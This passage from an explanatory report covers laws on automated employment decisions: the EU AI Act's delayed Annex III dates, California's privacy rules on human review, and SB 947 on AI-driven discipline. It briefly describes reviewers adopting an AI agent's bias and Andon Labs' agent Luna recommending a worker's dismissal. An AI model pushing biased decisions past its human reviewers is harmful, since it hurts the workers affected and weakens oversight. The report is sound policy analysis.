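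These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026.

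California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions will have to notify people beforehand, let them opt out in many cases and give them access to information about its use (law firm Mayer Brown, 2026). The rules cover employment decisions but generally apply only to medium-sized and large for-profit employers, according to the employment law firm Littler.

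The duties apply only to decisions made without human involvement, and the rules define that involvement fairly strictly. As quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), they require the reviewer to know how to interpret the technology's output, to analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. According to Mondaq, a business also doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

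A reviewer who clicks through every recommendation would fail the second condition, but this is hard to prove from a log that contains only the clicks. The rules also set no minimum catch rate, so a careful reviewer could satisfy all three conditions and still adopt the agent's bias, as participants did in the University of Washington experiment. An employer that tested its reviewers with planted errors would have much better evidence that they actually check the recommendations.

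California has gone further for current employees. On 30 September 2026, the governor signed Senate Bill 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must verify the decision using information from outside the system, as Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) explains.

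Andon Labs had people review its agent Luna's recommendation to fire a shop worker in San Francisco. Under the new law, the reviewers would have to check the 17 late shifts against a separate source, such as the worker's account or a colleague's, instead of just reading Luna's reasons and agreeing with them.
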